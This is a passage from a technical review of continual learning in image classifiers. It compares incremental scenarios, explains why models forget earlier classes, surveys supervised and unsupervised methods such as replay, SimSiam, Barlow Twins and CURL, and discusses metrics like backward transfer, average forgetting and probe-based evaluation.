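In the class-incremental scenario, naive training scored almost exactly 20%, which is what a model would score if it classified the last two digits perfectly and got every earlier digit wrong. In the domain-incremental scenario, it scored almost exactly 60%, which is what a model would score if it were perfect on the last task and guessed on the other four. In the task-incremental scenario, its score of 84.3% implies an accuracy of about 80% on the four earlier tasks, if accuracy on the last was near 100%.

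Elastic weight consolidation nearly matches joint training in the first scenario and barely beats naive training in the third. van de Ven and colleagues hypothesise that regularisation gives the model no way to compare classes that never appear together. It can preserve the distinction between 0 and 1 while the model learns to separate 2 from 3, but this doesn't teach the model to tell a 1 from a 2. Replay allows this comparison during training, because old and new digits contribute to the same update. Template-based methods make it at test time, when they match the image against every class. The hypothesis fits the results well. Domain-incremental learning doesn't require the model to separate digits from different pairs, but every task trains the same two outputs, so a later task can still overwrite an earlier decision.

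Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, tested more directly how much the task identity matters. They trained models on Split MNIST with ten shared outputs. Elastic weight consolidation and a related Bayesian method that stored no examples ended up classifying only the latest task correctly. Farquhar and Gal then repeated the experiment with the same training but blocked the outputs for digits outside the correct task at test time, and all the methods did well. The models could still distinguish 0 from 1, but they failed without the task identity because the outputs for digits from later tasks scored higher.

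In the task-incremental scenario, training a separate small network for each task, with the same total number of weights as the single shared network, is a stricter baseline than naive training. These networks reached 99.6%. Elastic weight consolidation, A-GEM and experience replay all beat naive training by more than 14 points but scored below 99.6%. A paper that compares its task-incremental method only with naive training may therefore report a smaller improvement than five small networks would give.

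On Split CIFAR-100, which divides 100 classes of small photographs into ten tasks, the order of the scenarios was much the same. Class-incremental accuracy was 7.7% for naive training, 8.2% for elastic weight consolidation, 37.6% for experience replay and 49.8% for joint training. Replaying images from a learned generator gave 90% on the digits of Split MNIST but less than 10% on the photographs. Split MNIST can expose a method that cannot handle a scenario, but success on it is weak evidence that a method will work on harder data.

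### What labels do to the old outputs

The softmax gradient explains part of the class-incremental failure. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a class's score is p_c − 1 for the correct class and p_c for every other class. Since p_c is always positive, a gradient step on an example of a new class pushes down the scores of all the old classes. *SS-IL* (Ahn, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) identifies this as the root cause of the bias towards new classes. In joint training, examples of the old classes push their scores back up, but naive sequential training no longer includes those examples.

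Suppose a model has learned 0 and 1 and is now training on equal numbers of 2s and 3s. Consider only the biases, the constants that the head adds to the scores. If all four scores start equal, each class has a probability of ¼. The average gradient is +¼ for the biases of 0 and 1 and −¼ for those of 2 and 3, so gradient descent lowers the first pair and raises the second. The next table shows the scores for an image of a 1 before this training and after each bias has moved by 2.

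| | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Score for 2 | Score for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on 2 and 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on 2 and 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The model now classifies the 1 as a 2 or a 3, but its score for 1 is still two points higher than its score for 0, as it was before. This image would therefore count as forgotten in a class-incremental test but not in a task-incremental one.

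In a real head, the length of each class's weight vector also affects the score. Lesort, George and Rish (2021), in *Continual learning in Deep Neural Networks*, froze the encoder and trained only the head on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes. At the end, the weight vectors and biases of the last two classes were clearly out of proportion to the rest. This kind of forgetting can therefore happen without any change in the features. It is usually milder when every task contains the same classes, because all the outputs are then trained together.

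One way to stop training from lowering the old classes' outputs is to compute the softmax over the current task's classes only. In *Class-incremental learning*, a survey of image classification methods, Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020) report that this causes significantly less forgetting when the learner stores no examples, and makes naive training a much stronger baseline. Two papers that use "fine-tuning" as a baseline may therefore train it with different losses. The restricted softmax doesn't compare old classes with new ones, so scores from different tasks may end up on different scales.

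A small buffer reduces the problem but does not remove it. Ahn and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in ten tasks, using distillation and 10,000 stored images. Its predictions for old classes were still heavily biased towards the newest task. Distillation can even preserve this bias, because it trains the new model to match the outputs of the old one, which were already biased towards the last classes the old model had learned.

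Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, measured how much of the accuracy loss comes from the last layer. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 in five steps of 20 classes, with distillation and a buffer of old images. They froze the features and retrained only the last layer on all the data, old and new. Accuracy on the 100 classes improved by 20%. A learner without the old data can't fix forgetting this way, but the result shows that the features held much more information than the biased last layer could use.

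Even the retrained head didn't match joint training, which suggests that the features themselves were damaged or incomplete. Masana and colleagues call one such gap inter-task confusion. Features that separate 0 from 1, and others that separate 2 from 3, need not separate 1 from 2, because no stage of training required it. Rescaling the old outputs cannot supply the missing features. The combined encoders of Hess and colleagues had a similar deficit, although they forgot nothing.

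### Recognising the task and classifying within it

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, split class-incremental prediction into two steps. If class j belongs to task k, then

P(class j) = P(class j | task k) × P(task k)

In class-incremental learning, the probability of a class is the product of its probability within its task and the probability that the input belongs to that task. Task-incremental learning requires only the first factor. If a model assigns the digit 1 a probability of 0.9 within the first task and assigns that task a probability of 0.5, the class-incremental probability is 0.45. Because the cross-entropy is a negative logarithm, the losses add up, so 0.11 for classifying within the task plus 0.69 for identifying the task gives 0.80.

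The product assumes that each input belongs to exactly one task. A model needn't compute the factors separately, since both can be derived from the outputs of any class-incremental classifier. Kim and colleagues prove that low losses on both steps are necessary and sufficient for a low class-incremental loss. They also link task recognition to out-of-distribution detection, deciding whether an input belongs to none of the classes a model was trained on. If every task has a good detector, the detector that accepts the image identifies the task. Conversely, good task recognition implies a good detector for each task.

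Experiments by Kim and colleagues suggest that recognizing the task is often the weak step. They tested HAT, a method that protects the parts of the network that earlier tasks use. On Split MNIST, it reached 99.9% accuracy with the task identity and 81.9% without it (the class-incremental setting). On CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, it reached 96.7% and 62.7%. They then kept HAT's protection but trained each task with CSI, a technique for out-of-distribution detection. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with the task identity rose by only 2 points, to 98.7%, but class-incremental accuracy rose by 25 points, to 87.8%, without any stored examples. CSI also uses heavier data augmentation and combines several predictions, which may have helped in other ways, but accuracy within tasks had little room to improve.

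A second test used a simpler detection technique to adjust the outputs of nine trained methods on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks. For eight of them, detection and class-incremental accuracy rose or fell together. For the ninth, Learning without Forgetting, detection got slightly worse but accuracy rose from 45.3% to 51.8%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the method's strong bias towards later tasks, which the adjustment happened to reduce. Good detection within each task is therefore not enough in practice if scores are not comparable across tasks.

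The theory covers what a finished model must achieve, but not how to train one. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, argue that an ordinary detector doesn't use helpful information that a continual learner may have, such as replay data and models of the other tasks. Their method uses both to predict the task. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) extends the theory to inputs that belong to none of the tasks learned so far, which a deployed classifier is likely to receive.

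### What to record about the setup

Using several output heads and providing the task identity at test time is the choice most likely to make a result look better than it is. It is legitimate if the identity will also be available in use, for example because the user selects the task, but the comparison should then include a separate network for each task.

Test batches can also reveal task identity indirectly. Kim and colleagues point out that the iTAML method identifies the task from a whole batch of test inputs, which must all come from the same task. When they gave it one image at a time, it reached only 33.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. The record should therefore include how test batches are composed, along with the number of heads and the classes that the training softmax covers.

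Known task boundaries help methods that act when a task ends, such as by saving a copy of the model or estimating which weights matter. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) supplies boundaries to the competing methods that need them, although its own method works without them. In use, one kind of data may change gradually into another, or an old kind may return. The term "task-agnostic" doesn't make clear whether a method needs boundaries, because according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, it can mean no task identity at test, none in training, no notice of task switches, or no distinct tasks at all. Some methods may be able to find the boundaries themselves. In an experiment by Farquhar and Gal, the uncertainty of a model with generative replay spiked at the start of each new task.

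Readers can easily overlook the number of passes through the data when a paper reports only training steps. On Split MNIST, van de Ven and colleagues used 2,000 batches of 128 images per task, and each task has about 12,000 images, so the model trained on each image about 21 times. Elastic weight consolidation and iCaRL also went through each task's data once more after training. The scores from this setup don't show how well these methods would perform in a single pass.

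The choice of tasks can also make a method look better than it is. A sequence of only two tasks is easier than a long one, and success on it doesn't show that a method will keep working as more tasks are added. Permuted MNIST, once a popular benchmark, creates each new task by scrambling the pixels of every digit in the same random way. Farquhar and Gal object that the scrambled images look nothing like the earlier ones, so a model's first predictions on them are uncertain. Real new data often resemble old data, and a model then makes confident mistakes, such as classifying a 1 as a 7, which it learned more recently. Pre-training on the same data as the later tasks can also inflate results, so Lesort and colleagues excluded encoders pre-trained on their test datasets.

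Experience replay achieved 88.8% on class-incremental Split MNIST, and an adequate record of that result would include the following details. The network trained on five tasks, with about 21 passes per task and no pre-training. It had one head with ten outputs, all of which were in the softmax throughout. Task boundaries were known during training, but task identity was not provided at test. Replay used 100 stored images per digit.

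## Setting up a task sequence without labels

In unsupervised continual learning, the datasets U₁, U₂, …, one per task, contain only inputs x. The model has no labels to predict, so it learns a representation intended to be useful later for classification or some other purpose. *Self-Supervised Models are Continual Learners* (Fini, Turrisi da Costa et al., 2021) defines the goal as finding an encoder that minimises a self-supervised loss summed over all the tasks. Naive sequential training can minimise only the current task's term of that sum, as in the supervised setup.

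Bagus, Gepperth and Lesort point out in *Beyond Supervised Continual Learning* that whether a setup counts as supervised depends on the loss. Researchers can therefore run both setups on the same images in the same order. In their class-incremental version, Fini and colleagues use the class labels to divide a dataset into tasks and then hide them from the model. In their data-incremental version, they shuffle the images before dividing them, so every task can contain every class. In the domain-incremental version, the classes stay the same but the images come from a different source in each task. These scenario names describe what the model must answer at test time when labels are used, but only how the data are divided when they are not.

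Whether a learner may revisit earlier data depends on the protocol, not on whether the data has labels. Privacy can be a reason to forbid it in either case, since a customer's photograph is just as private without its label. Fini and colleagues discard each task's images before the next task, while Madaan and colleagues let some of their unsupervised methods keep a buffer of earlier data. *Unsupervised Continual Clustering via Forward-Backward Knowledge Distillation* (2026) rules out both labels and replay.

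Task boundaries are separate from data labels, and Bagus and colleagues rate the annotation of data and of tasks on separate scales. In the class-incremental scenario, the labels reveal the boundaries, because the first example labelled "dog" shows that a new task has begun. An unsupervised learner must either be told about the change or detect it from the inputs. Fini and colleagues tell the model when each task starts.

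### How images supply their own training signal

SimSiam and Barlow Twins, two common self-supervised methods, make two views of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours at random. They train the encoder to produce similar features for both views, assuming that these changes leave the content of the image intact.

The two-weight model shows why matching the views is not enough. Suppose the two views of task A's input are (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2). Their outputs differ by 0.4(w₁ − w₂), so they match whenever w₁ = w₂. The weights (0, 0) meet this condition but give an output of 0 for every input. This failure is called collapse, and each self-supervised method needs a way to prevent it.

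Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, introduced SimSiam. One training step works as follows:

1. Make two random views, x′ and x″, of an image.
2. Pass both through the encoder, which here includes a small projection network, to get the vectors z′ and z″.
3. Pass these through a second small network, the predictor, to get p′ and p″.
4. Compare each prediction with the other view's vector, using the negative cosine similarity D(p, z) = −(p · z) / (‖p‖ ‖z‖).
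5. Change the weights to reduce the loss L = ½ D(p′, stopgrad(z″)) + ½ D(p″, stopgrad(z′)).

If p′ is (1, 0) and z″ is (0.6, 0.8), D is −0.6, and it reaches its minimum of −1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. "Stopgrad" means that the gradient treats z as a constant, so each term trains the network only through the prediction p. After 100 passes over ImageNet, a linear classifier on SimSiam's features reached 67.7% accuracy. Without the stop-gradient, it reached 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. The training loss had still quickly fallen to its minimum of −1, so a low loss is not evidence of useful features. Chen and He detected the collapse by measuring how much each output varied across images, which requires no labels.

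Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, prevent collapse through the loss itself. They pass two views of every image in a batch through the same network, and calculate the correlation C_ij between feature i in the first set of views and feature j in the second. The loss is

L = Σ_i (1 − C_ii)² + λ Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} C_ij²

The first term is small when each feature has similar values for both views of an image. The second is small when different features are uncorrelated, so they don't all record the same thing. If a network has only two features and both measure brightness, all four correlations are 1, so the first term is zero and the second is 2λ, or 0.01 with the paper's λ = 0.005. In a shortened training run on ImageNet, the full loss gave 71.4% accuracy with a linear classifier, the first term alone gave 57.3%, and the second alone gave 0.1%.

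Madaan and colleagues apply both losses to one task after another. Each loss depends only on the current batch, so naive training on vehicles has no term that preserves the features that distinguished cats from dogs. The model also has no "cat" and "dog" outputs, which training a softmax classifier on vehicles would push down, so any forgetting has to come from changes in the features.

In masked reconstruction, the model instead learns to fill in missing parts of the image. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, divide each image into 196 patches and hide 75% of them, leaving 49 visible. The encoder processes the visible patches, and a smaller decoder predicts the pixels of the hidden ones. The loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches, and the decoder is not needed after training. Aouaidjia and colleagues also train by reconstruction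 in their continual learning method, but without masking. They use several small representations that specialise in different parts of the image, and protect the important weights of each one separately.

### Inferring the tasks with CURL

Rao, Visin and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Unsupervised Representation Learning*, go further and give the learner neither class labels nor task boundaries. Their method, CURL, is a generative model that assumes each image arises in three steps. It first picks a component y from a list, then draws a feature vector z from that component's own Gaussian distribution, and finally decodes z into an image x:

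p(x, y, z) = p(y) p(z | y) p(x | z)

The paper treats y as the task, but on digits it behaves more like a cluster of similar images. For a given image, an encoder estimates the probability q(y = k | x) of each component k, and the distribution of z under that component. Training maximises

Σ_k q(y = k | x) [log p(x | z_k) − KL(q(z | x, y = k) ‖ p(z | y = k))] − KL(q(y | x) ‖ p(y))

where z_k is a sample from the encoder's distribution for component k, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The first part rewards components that reconstruct the image well. The two KL terms keep the features close to what each component expects, and the choice of components close to a fixed prior.

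CURL adds components as needed. It sets aside images to which it assigns a low probability. Once it has collected enough, it copies the existing component that fits them best and trains the copy on them for a few steps. Each new component adds about 10,000 weights to the 2.5 million that all components share.

The shared weights are still prone to forgetting, so CURL also uses generative replay. It keeps an earlier snapshot of the model and alternates between training on real batches and on batches generated by the snapshot. Snapshot timing matters a great deal, as the next table shows for MNIST digits presented one class at a time. Cluster accuracy is the share of images labelled correctly when each image gets the most common digit in its component. The last column is the error of a ten-nearest-neighbour classifier in feature space.

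| When CURL takes a snapshot | Components | Cluster accuracy | Nearest-neighbour error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every change of class | 25 | 77.7% | 6.3% |
| Ten times as often | 38 | 49.1% | 15.0% |
| Before adding a component | 35 | 57.8% | 12.1% |
| Never (no replay) | 56 | 45.4% | 17.5% |

Only the third version both uses replay and chooses its snapshots without a schedule. Rao and colleagues write that it largely recovers the first version's performance, but by either measure it closes only about a third of the gap between the second version and the first. CURL can work without boundaries, but it did much better when its snapshots coincided with them. The third version's cluster accuracy rose to 64.9% when the change was gradual, with new digits slowly becoming more common in the batches.

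A low nearest-neighbour error on MNIST is weak evidence that a method has learned and kept a good representation. In a separate test with a larger feature space, CURL trained in sequence had an error of 4.6% with three neighbours. The same classifier had an error of 3.0% on raw pixels, which involve no learning and cannot be forgotten. CURL's experiments use only MNIST and Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, and Madaan and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for high-resolution images.

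### Clusters in place of labels

Another approach is to generate the missing labels and use supervised methods. *Unsupervised Continual Learning Via Pseudo Labels* (He and Zhu, 2021) takes the model from the previous task, removes its last layer and computes features for all the new images. The k-means algorithm groups these features into clusters, and the cluster numbers, added to the number of classes already learned, become pseudo-labels. After 20 classes, for example, images in cluster 3 get the label 23. The model trains on these labels with an existing continual learning method. For replay, the method stores 20 images per cluster, chosen to represent the cluster's mean, with their pseudo-labels.

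He and Zhu tested six supervised methods on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, replacing the true labels with pseudo-labels. This reduced average accuracy by 1.5 to 29.5 percentage points, with a mean of 11.4. The largest drops came when ImageNet classes arrived 100 at a time.

The approach is only partly unsupervised, because the first task has true labels, every later image belongs to a new class, and the learner knows how many new classes each task contains. The labelled first task seems to matter a lot. With ten new CIFAR-100 classes per task, the baseline method reached an average accuracy of 48.2%. It reached 39.9% when all the pseudo-labels came from the features learned on the labelled first task, but only 9.5% when they came from an untrained network. A project with no labels at all is therefore unlikely to reach the published accuracy.

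Pseudo-labels also bring back the softmax head, and with it the competition between old and new classes. They create a new problem too, because the clusters depend on features that keep changing during training. Recomputing the clusters every ten passes reduced average accuracy from 48.2% to 41.5%, so He and Zhu keep them fixed within each task. In *Unsupervised Continual Clustering via Forward-Backward Knowledge Distillation*, clustering is itself the goal, and forgetting means that the cluster assignments for earlier tasks get worse.

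### Offline and online protocols

Most work on unsupervised continual learning is offline, according to the survey *Lifelong Representations* (Masip, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, 2026). This protocol allows repeated passes over each task's data, which self-supervised losses tend to need. Fini and colleagues made 500 passes over each CIFAR-100 task, compared with about 21 in the labelled Split MNIST experiments. They also found that long training makes replay less useful, because the model trains on the few stored images so often that it overfits to them.

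Online streams usually have no task boundaries. *CLA* (Cignoni, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) adds a fixed limit on computation to this setting. Its method aligns the current representation with past ones. Because there is no boundary at which to save a copy of the old model, it uses a running average of the model's weights instead. It also keeps a buffer of the most recent images for replay. Masip and colleagues mention a measure for comparing methods under such limits, which counts backward passes, the step that computes gradients.

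Small batches can also cause problems because some losses compare the images within a batch. Contrastive losses, which push the features of different images apart, are especially sensitive to batch size. SimSiam does not compare different images, and its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 68.1% to 66.1% when Chen and He reduced the batch size from 256 to 64.

Papers use "online" loosely in this setup as well. The online version of He and Zhu's method trains on each image once, but it needs all of the task's images beforehand to compute the clusters, so it would not work on a stream that the learner has to process as it arrives.

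### Reading the representation with labelled data

An encoder trained without labels makes no predictions that anyone could mark as right or wrong. To evaluate it, researchers freeze the encoder, compute features for a set of labelled examples and fit a simple classifier to them. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a test image the most common label among the labelled examples with the most similar features. A linear probe learns a matrix W that minimises the classification loss on the labelled examples,

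W* = argmin_W ℒ(W f(X), Y)

where X holds the inputs, Y their labels, and f does not change.

The labelled examples used to fit the probe often come from every task. Hess and colleagues let the encoder see only the current data and any buffered examples, but fit the probe on the training data of all stages. A supervised class-incremental model is normally tested with the head it learned in sequence, without refitting that head on data from all stages.

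The two-weight model shows how much difference this can make. After training on A and then on B, its output was 1 for A, where the target is 2, and 0 for B, which is correct. If we treat the output as a frozen feature and fit a probe that multiplies it by a constant, a multiplier of 2 solves both tasks, so by this measure the model has forgotten nothing. But finding the multiplier required A's example and its target, which the learner no longer had. If the feature had collapsed to 0 for both inputs, no multiplier would have worked.

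The choice of labelled examples also affects what the probe tests. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) fits a probe on the original task's training data and measures forgetting as the change in the probe's accuracy after a new task. If task one contains only cats and dogs, this probe only has to separate cats from dogs. A probe fitted on all tasks must also separate cats from trucks, which the encoder never saw together. The two probes differ much as task-incremental and class-incremental tests do.

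A linear probe's accuracy also depends on how many labels it is fitted on. Fini and colleagues used their own method to train a Barlow Twins encoder sequentially on ImageNet-100, then fitted linear probes on it. Accuracy was 68.2% with all the labels, 60.3% with 10% of them and 47.0% with 1%. Someone who plans to use the encoder with only a few labelled images will learn more from the results of a probe fitted on about as many.

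*Improving Representational Continuity via Continued Pretraining* (2023) typically uses a small amount of data from each task, and adds a third option, fine-tuning the whole model on that data. Fine-tuning changes the features, so it measures how easily the model can relearn a task rather than what its frozen features still hold. For masked autoencoders, the choice of evaluation method can change the conclusion. When He and colleagues increased the decoder from one block of layers to eight, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 73.5% with a linear probe, but only from 84.8% to 84.9% with fine-tuning. Masip and colleagues regard fine-tuning as the better guide for these models, and note that the field has no standard evaluation.

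A classifier can do fairly well even on poor features, as it did on the raw pixels of MNIST, so an untrained encoder is a useful control. Fini and colleagues subtract the accuracy of a probe on a random network when they measure how much earlier tasks help with later ones.

On public benchmarks, the evaluator can always go back to the old data, but an organisation that deletes its old records loses this option. Before deleting them, it needs to find out whether it may keep a small labelled set for evaluation. Without old records, it can still test the encoder on a new labelled dataset, but this measures how general the features are, not whether the encoder still separates the old classes. Labels also influence training if the developers use a probe's accuracy to choose the learning rate or the stopping point, and if the probe covers old tasks, old data influence it too.

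### The two setups side by side

The table compares a class-incremental model with an encoder trained with a self-supervised loss such as SimSiam's. Either learner may keep a buffer only if the access rules allow one.

| | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| What a buffer stores | Inputs with labels, sometimes also the old model's outputs | Inputs alone, sometimes also the old model's features |
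| Whether old classes compete at a head | Yes, if the softmax covers old and new classes | No, because training uses no class outputs |
| Whether training needs task boundaries | Only for methods that act when a task ends, and new labels often reveal them | Only for methods that act when a task ends, and the learner must be told or detect them |
| What the evaluator reads | Predictions of the head learned in sequence | Predictions of a classifier fitted afterwards on frozen features, using labelled data |
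| What "forgetting" refers to | More wrong answers on old tasks, whether the features or the head changed | Features that separate the old classes less well |

Neither CURL nor He and Zhu's pseudo-label method fits either column exactly. CURL's buffer holds images that it models poorly and still has to learn, while its replay comes from a generator. He and Zhu's method belongs mostly in the first column, except that its stored labels are guesses and the evaluator needs true labels to match each cluster to a class.

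The differences in the last two rows can distort a comparison between the setups. If one paper reports the accuracy of a supervised head and another that of an unsupervised probe, the second model has benefited from labelled old data that the first did not get. Madaan and colleagues avoid this by freezing the supervised encoders as well and applying the same nearest-neighbour classifier to both. Fini and colleagues do the same with a linear probe.

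## Measuring how much of the earlier tasks is lost

A single accuracy figure at the end of training can't show whether a model forgot a task or never learned it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, therefore test the model on every task after every stage. The results form an accuracy matrix, in which a_{k,j} is the test accuracy on task j after training on task k. In this example with three tasks, the accuracies are in percent:

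| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 90 | – | – |
| After stage 2 | 93 | 92 | – |
| After stage 3 | 60 | 74 | 90 |

The diagonal (90, 92, 90) gives the accuracy on each task right after the model learned it, and the bottom row gives the accuracy on each task after the model learned all three. Average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, (60 + 74 + 90) / 3 = 74.7.

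Backward transfer is the average change since each task's own stage. With T tasks, it is

BWT = Σ_{j<T} (a_{T,j} − a_{j,j}) / (T − 1)

Here that is ((60 − 90) + (74 − 92)) / 2 = −24. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, instead measure the fall from each task's highest earlier accuracy. Average forgetting is

F = Σ_{j<T} (max_{k<T} a_{k,j} − a_{T,j}) / (T − 1)

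or ((93 − 60) + (92 − 74)) / 2 = 25.5.

The two measures differ because training on task 2 raised the accuracy on task 1 from 90 to 93. Forgetting includes the later loss of those 3 points and backward transfer does not, a difference of 1.5 points when averaged over two tasks. Chaudhry and colleagues prefer to measure from the peak because backward transfer leaves out what happened between a task's own stage and the end. However, the peak is the highest of several noisy measurements, so it tends to be slightly too high, especially for early tasks in a long sequence. Both measures are still used, for example in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other physical systems.

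In a class-incremental test, accuracy on an old task can also fall because each stage adds more wrong answers to choose from. To measure forgetting alone, the evaluator can limit the choices to each task's own classes.

### Why a model that learns little forgets little

Suppose a second model scores 90, 50 and 50 on the three tasks right after learning them, and these scores never change. Its forgetting and backward transfer are both zero, but its average accuracy is only 63.3. It looks far better than the first model if we compare only forgetting, although it is worse at two of the three tasks.

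Chaudhry and colleagues call the inability to learn a new task intransigence. They measure it as a jointly trained model's accuracy on that task minus a_{k,k}, the continual learner's accuracy right after learning it. If joint training reached 94 on task 3, the first model's intransigence would be 4 and the second's 44. A strong penalty on weight changes can produce results like the second model's.

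The number of passes over the data can have a similar effect. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network naively on 20 tasks, each with handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass per task, backward transfer was −8 points and final average accuracy was 53%. With five passes, they were −40 points and 43%. These figures imply that the one-pass network averaged only about 61% on the tasks right after learning them, compared with about 81% for the five-pass network, so it had less accuracy to lose. But low forgetting doesn't have to come from weak learning. Their own method, which uses stored examples to restrict the updates, reached 86% in a single pass, with a backward transfer of +5 points.

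### Forgetting in the head and in the features

Accuracy can also collapse while the encoder still holds the information needed for the old task. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, by Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), illustrates this with a thought experiment. Suppose an encoder gives cats the features (3, 1) and dogs (1, 3), and the head predicts "cat" when the first feature is larger. If later training swaps the two features, the head misclassifies every image, but a new linear probe can still classify them all correctly because cats and dogs are as easy to separate as before.

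Davari and colleagues compare the accuracy of the original head, which they call observed accuracy, with the accuracy of a new probe. They trained a network on ImageNet and then on three much smaller datasets of indoor scenes, birds (CUB) and flowers. Under naive training, observed accuracy on ImageNet fell steeply, but probe accuracy fell much less and came close to that of methods designed to prevent forgetting. Naive training with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of images from the same class, retained more probe accuracy than Learning without Forgetting.

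Elastic weight consolidation with a strong penalty kept the most ImageNet accuracy by either measure, but it reduced accuracy on the new tasks. It reached 42.1% on scenes, 38.3% on birds and 79.1% on flowers, compared with 56.9%, 54.5% and 89.3% for naive training.

The choice of measure made a large difference in a repeat with a larger network and larger images. ImageNet accuracy was 71.6% before the network trained on birds. Afterwards, observed accuracy was 50.9% with naive training and 63.6% with Learning without Forgetting, a difference of 12.7 points. Probe accuracy was 64.5% and 67.2%, a difference of 2.7 points. Learning without Forgetting therefore helped mostly by keeping the head matched to the features.

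Davari and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks with the task identity given at test time. The table shows accuracy in percent after the final task.

| Method | Task 1, original head | Task 1, new probe | All tasks, original heads | All tasks, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | 20.8 | 64.8 | 35.5 | 70.8 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 36.2 | 70.1 | 47.7 | 73.4 |
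| Replay, 5 images per class | 52.1 | 74.2 | 54.8 | 75.7 |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 61.3 | 76.0 | 65.2 | 76.4 |

Right after learning task 1, the naively trained network scored 82.2% on it with the original head. Its accuracy had fallen by 61 points by the end, and a new probe recovered 44 of them. The choice of measure also affects conclusions about network size. Making the layers four times as wide raised the naive network's final observed accuracy on task 1 by 0.4 points and its probe accuracy by 5.7 points.

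Features can change a lot without losing much information. In a two-task version of CIFAR-10, the last block's features before and after the second task had a similarity of 0.22 (1 means identical up to rotation and scaling), but a probe on that block lost only 5.7 points. Probes on the earliest blocks lost nothing, which agrees with evidence from Ramasesh and colleagues that forgetting is concentrated near the output.

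Davari and colleagues also tested a way to repair the head with only five old images per class, kept out of training until the end. They trained naively with the contrastive loss, then classified each image by the nearest class average. Average accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 35.5% for ordinary naive training and 70.8% for fully fitted probes on the same features. *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) uses another measure between the two extremes, giving the model a few examples of a task and ten gradient steps before testing it. The learning rate for those steps differs between methods, so the measure itself needs tuning.

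### Are small losses in the features harmless?

Davari and colleagues concluded that naive training often causes little forgetting in the features and keeps the critical information. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, accept that the absolute losses can be small but dispute that conclusion. They point out that a probe can score well on a task before the encoder has trained on it, because other tasks have already taught useful features. Training on the task itself may then add little to the features, and most of that addition may later be lost.

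They therefore divide the loss by the gain:

relative forgetting of task j = (a_{j,j} − a_{k,j}) / (a_{j,j} − a_{j−1,j})

where k is a later stage. Suppose a probe's accuracy rises from 70% to 86% during a task and later falls to 71%. The absolute loss is only 15 points, but it is 94% of what the model gained from the task. An original head that goes from 20%, which is chance for five classes, to 86% and back loses 66 points, or 100% of its gain.

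Hess, Verwimp and colleagues trained a network on 19 tasks of five classes each from MiniImageNet, a set of photographs, and kept a twentieth task for testing. Relative forgetting was about as severe in the features as at the output, except for the first few tasks. Features from the first task appeared to last much longer. Davari and colleagues' main experiments follow the first task, where retention appears strongest, although they report similar trends for some later tasks.

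Hess, Verwimp and colleagues measured how much a network retained from a task by comparing it with a second network trained on the same sequence without that task. Right after the task, a probe on the first network scored 12 to 23 points higher on it than a probe on the second. At the end of the sequence, the advantage was 0.1 to 2.3 points, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Almost all the performance that seemed to be retained from a task could therefore have come from training on the others.

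The lost features would have helped with new tasks. Combining the features of encoder copies saved after every task gave a probe accuracy on the twentieth task 36.5 points higher than with an untrained encoder. The naively trained encoder improved by 24.9 points. Most of its improvement came from the first task, and after that task the combined copies gained almost three times as much as it did.

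Reducing forgetting didn't always bring this benefit. Replay with 20 images per class and a method that penalises changes to important weights both forgot less than naive training, but improved on the twentieth task by about the same amount, 24.7 and 25.9 points. They had also learned each task less well initially. PackNet, which reserves separate weights for each task, forgot nothing but improved by only 19.5 points. Learning without Forgetting improved by 32.1 points.

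The disagreement is mostly about what the measurement is for. If a team can refit the head and only needs the old tasks to work, absolute probe accuracy is the relevant figure, and it may be acceptable after naive training. If the encoder is supposed to keep improving as tasks arrive, the test with an omitted task is more informative, because a serious failure may cause only a small absolute loss.

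### Why perfect retention still falls short of joint training

The combined encoder copies of Hess, Jha and colleagues forgot nothing, yet they did worse than training on the accumulated data. The full set of comparisons separates forgetting from other causes. Each dataset's four random chunks had the same distribution, so no chunk introduced new classes or a new kind of image. The researchers compared:

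- naive training, which uses one chunk at a time;
- an ensemble of the copies saved after each chunk of naive training;
- incremental joint training, which continues from the previous weights but uses all the chunks seen so far;
- ordinary joint training, which starts from scratch with all four chunks.

All four had the same total number of training steps. The table gives the final accuracy of the linear probes in percent. I-JEPA is a self-supervised method that predicts the features of masked image regions.

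| Training | Naive | Ensemble | Incremental joint | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, CIFAR-100 | 64.6 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 75.2 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-100 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 82.8 | 83.7 |
| Barlow Twins, ImageNet-100 | 69.3 | 71.3 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| I-JEPA, ImageNet-100 | 53.8 | 59.8 | 62.6 | 69.4 |

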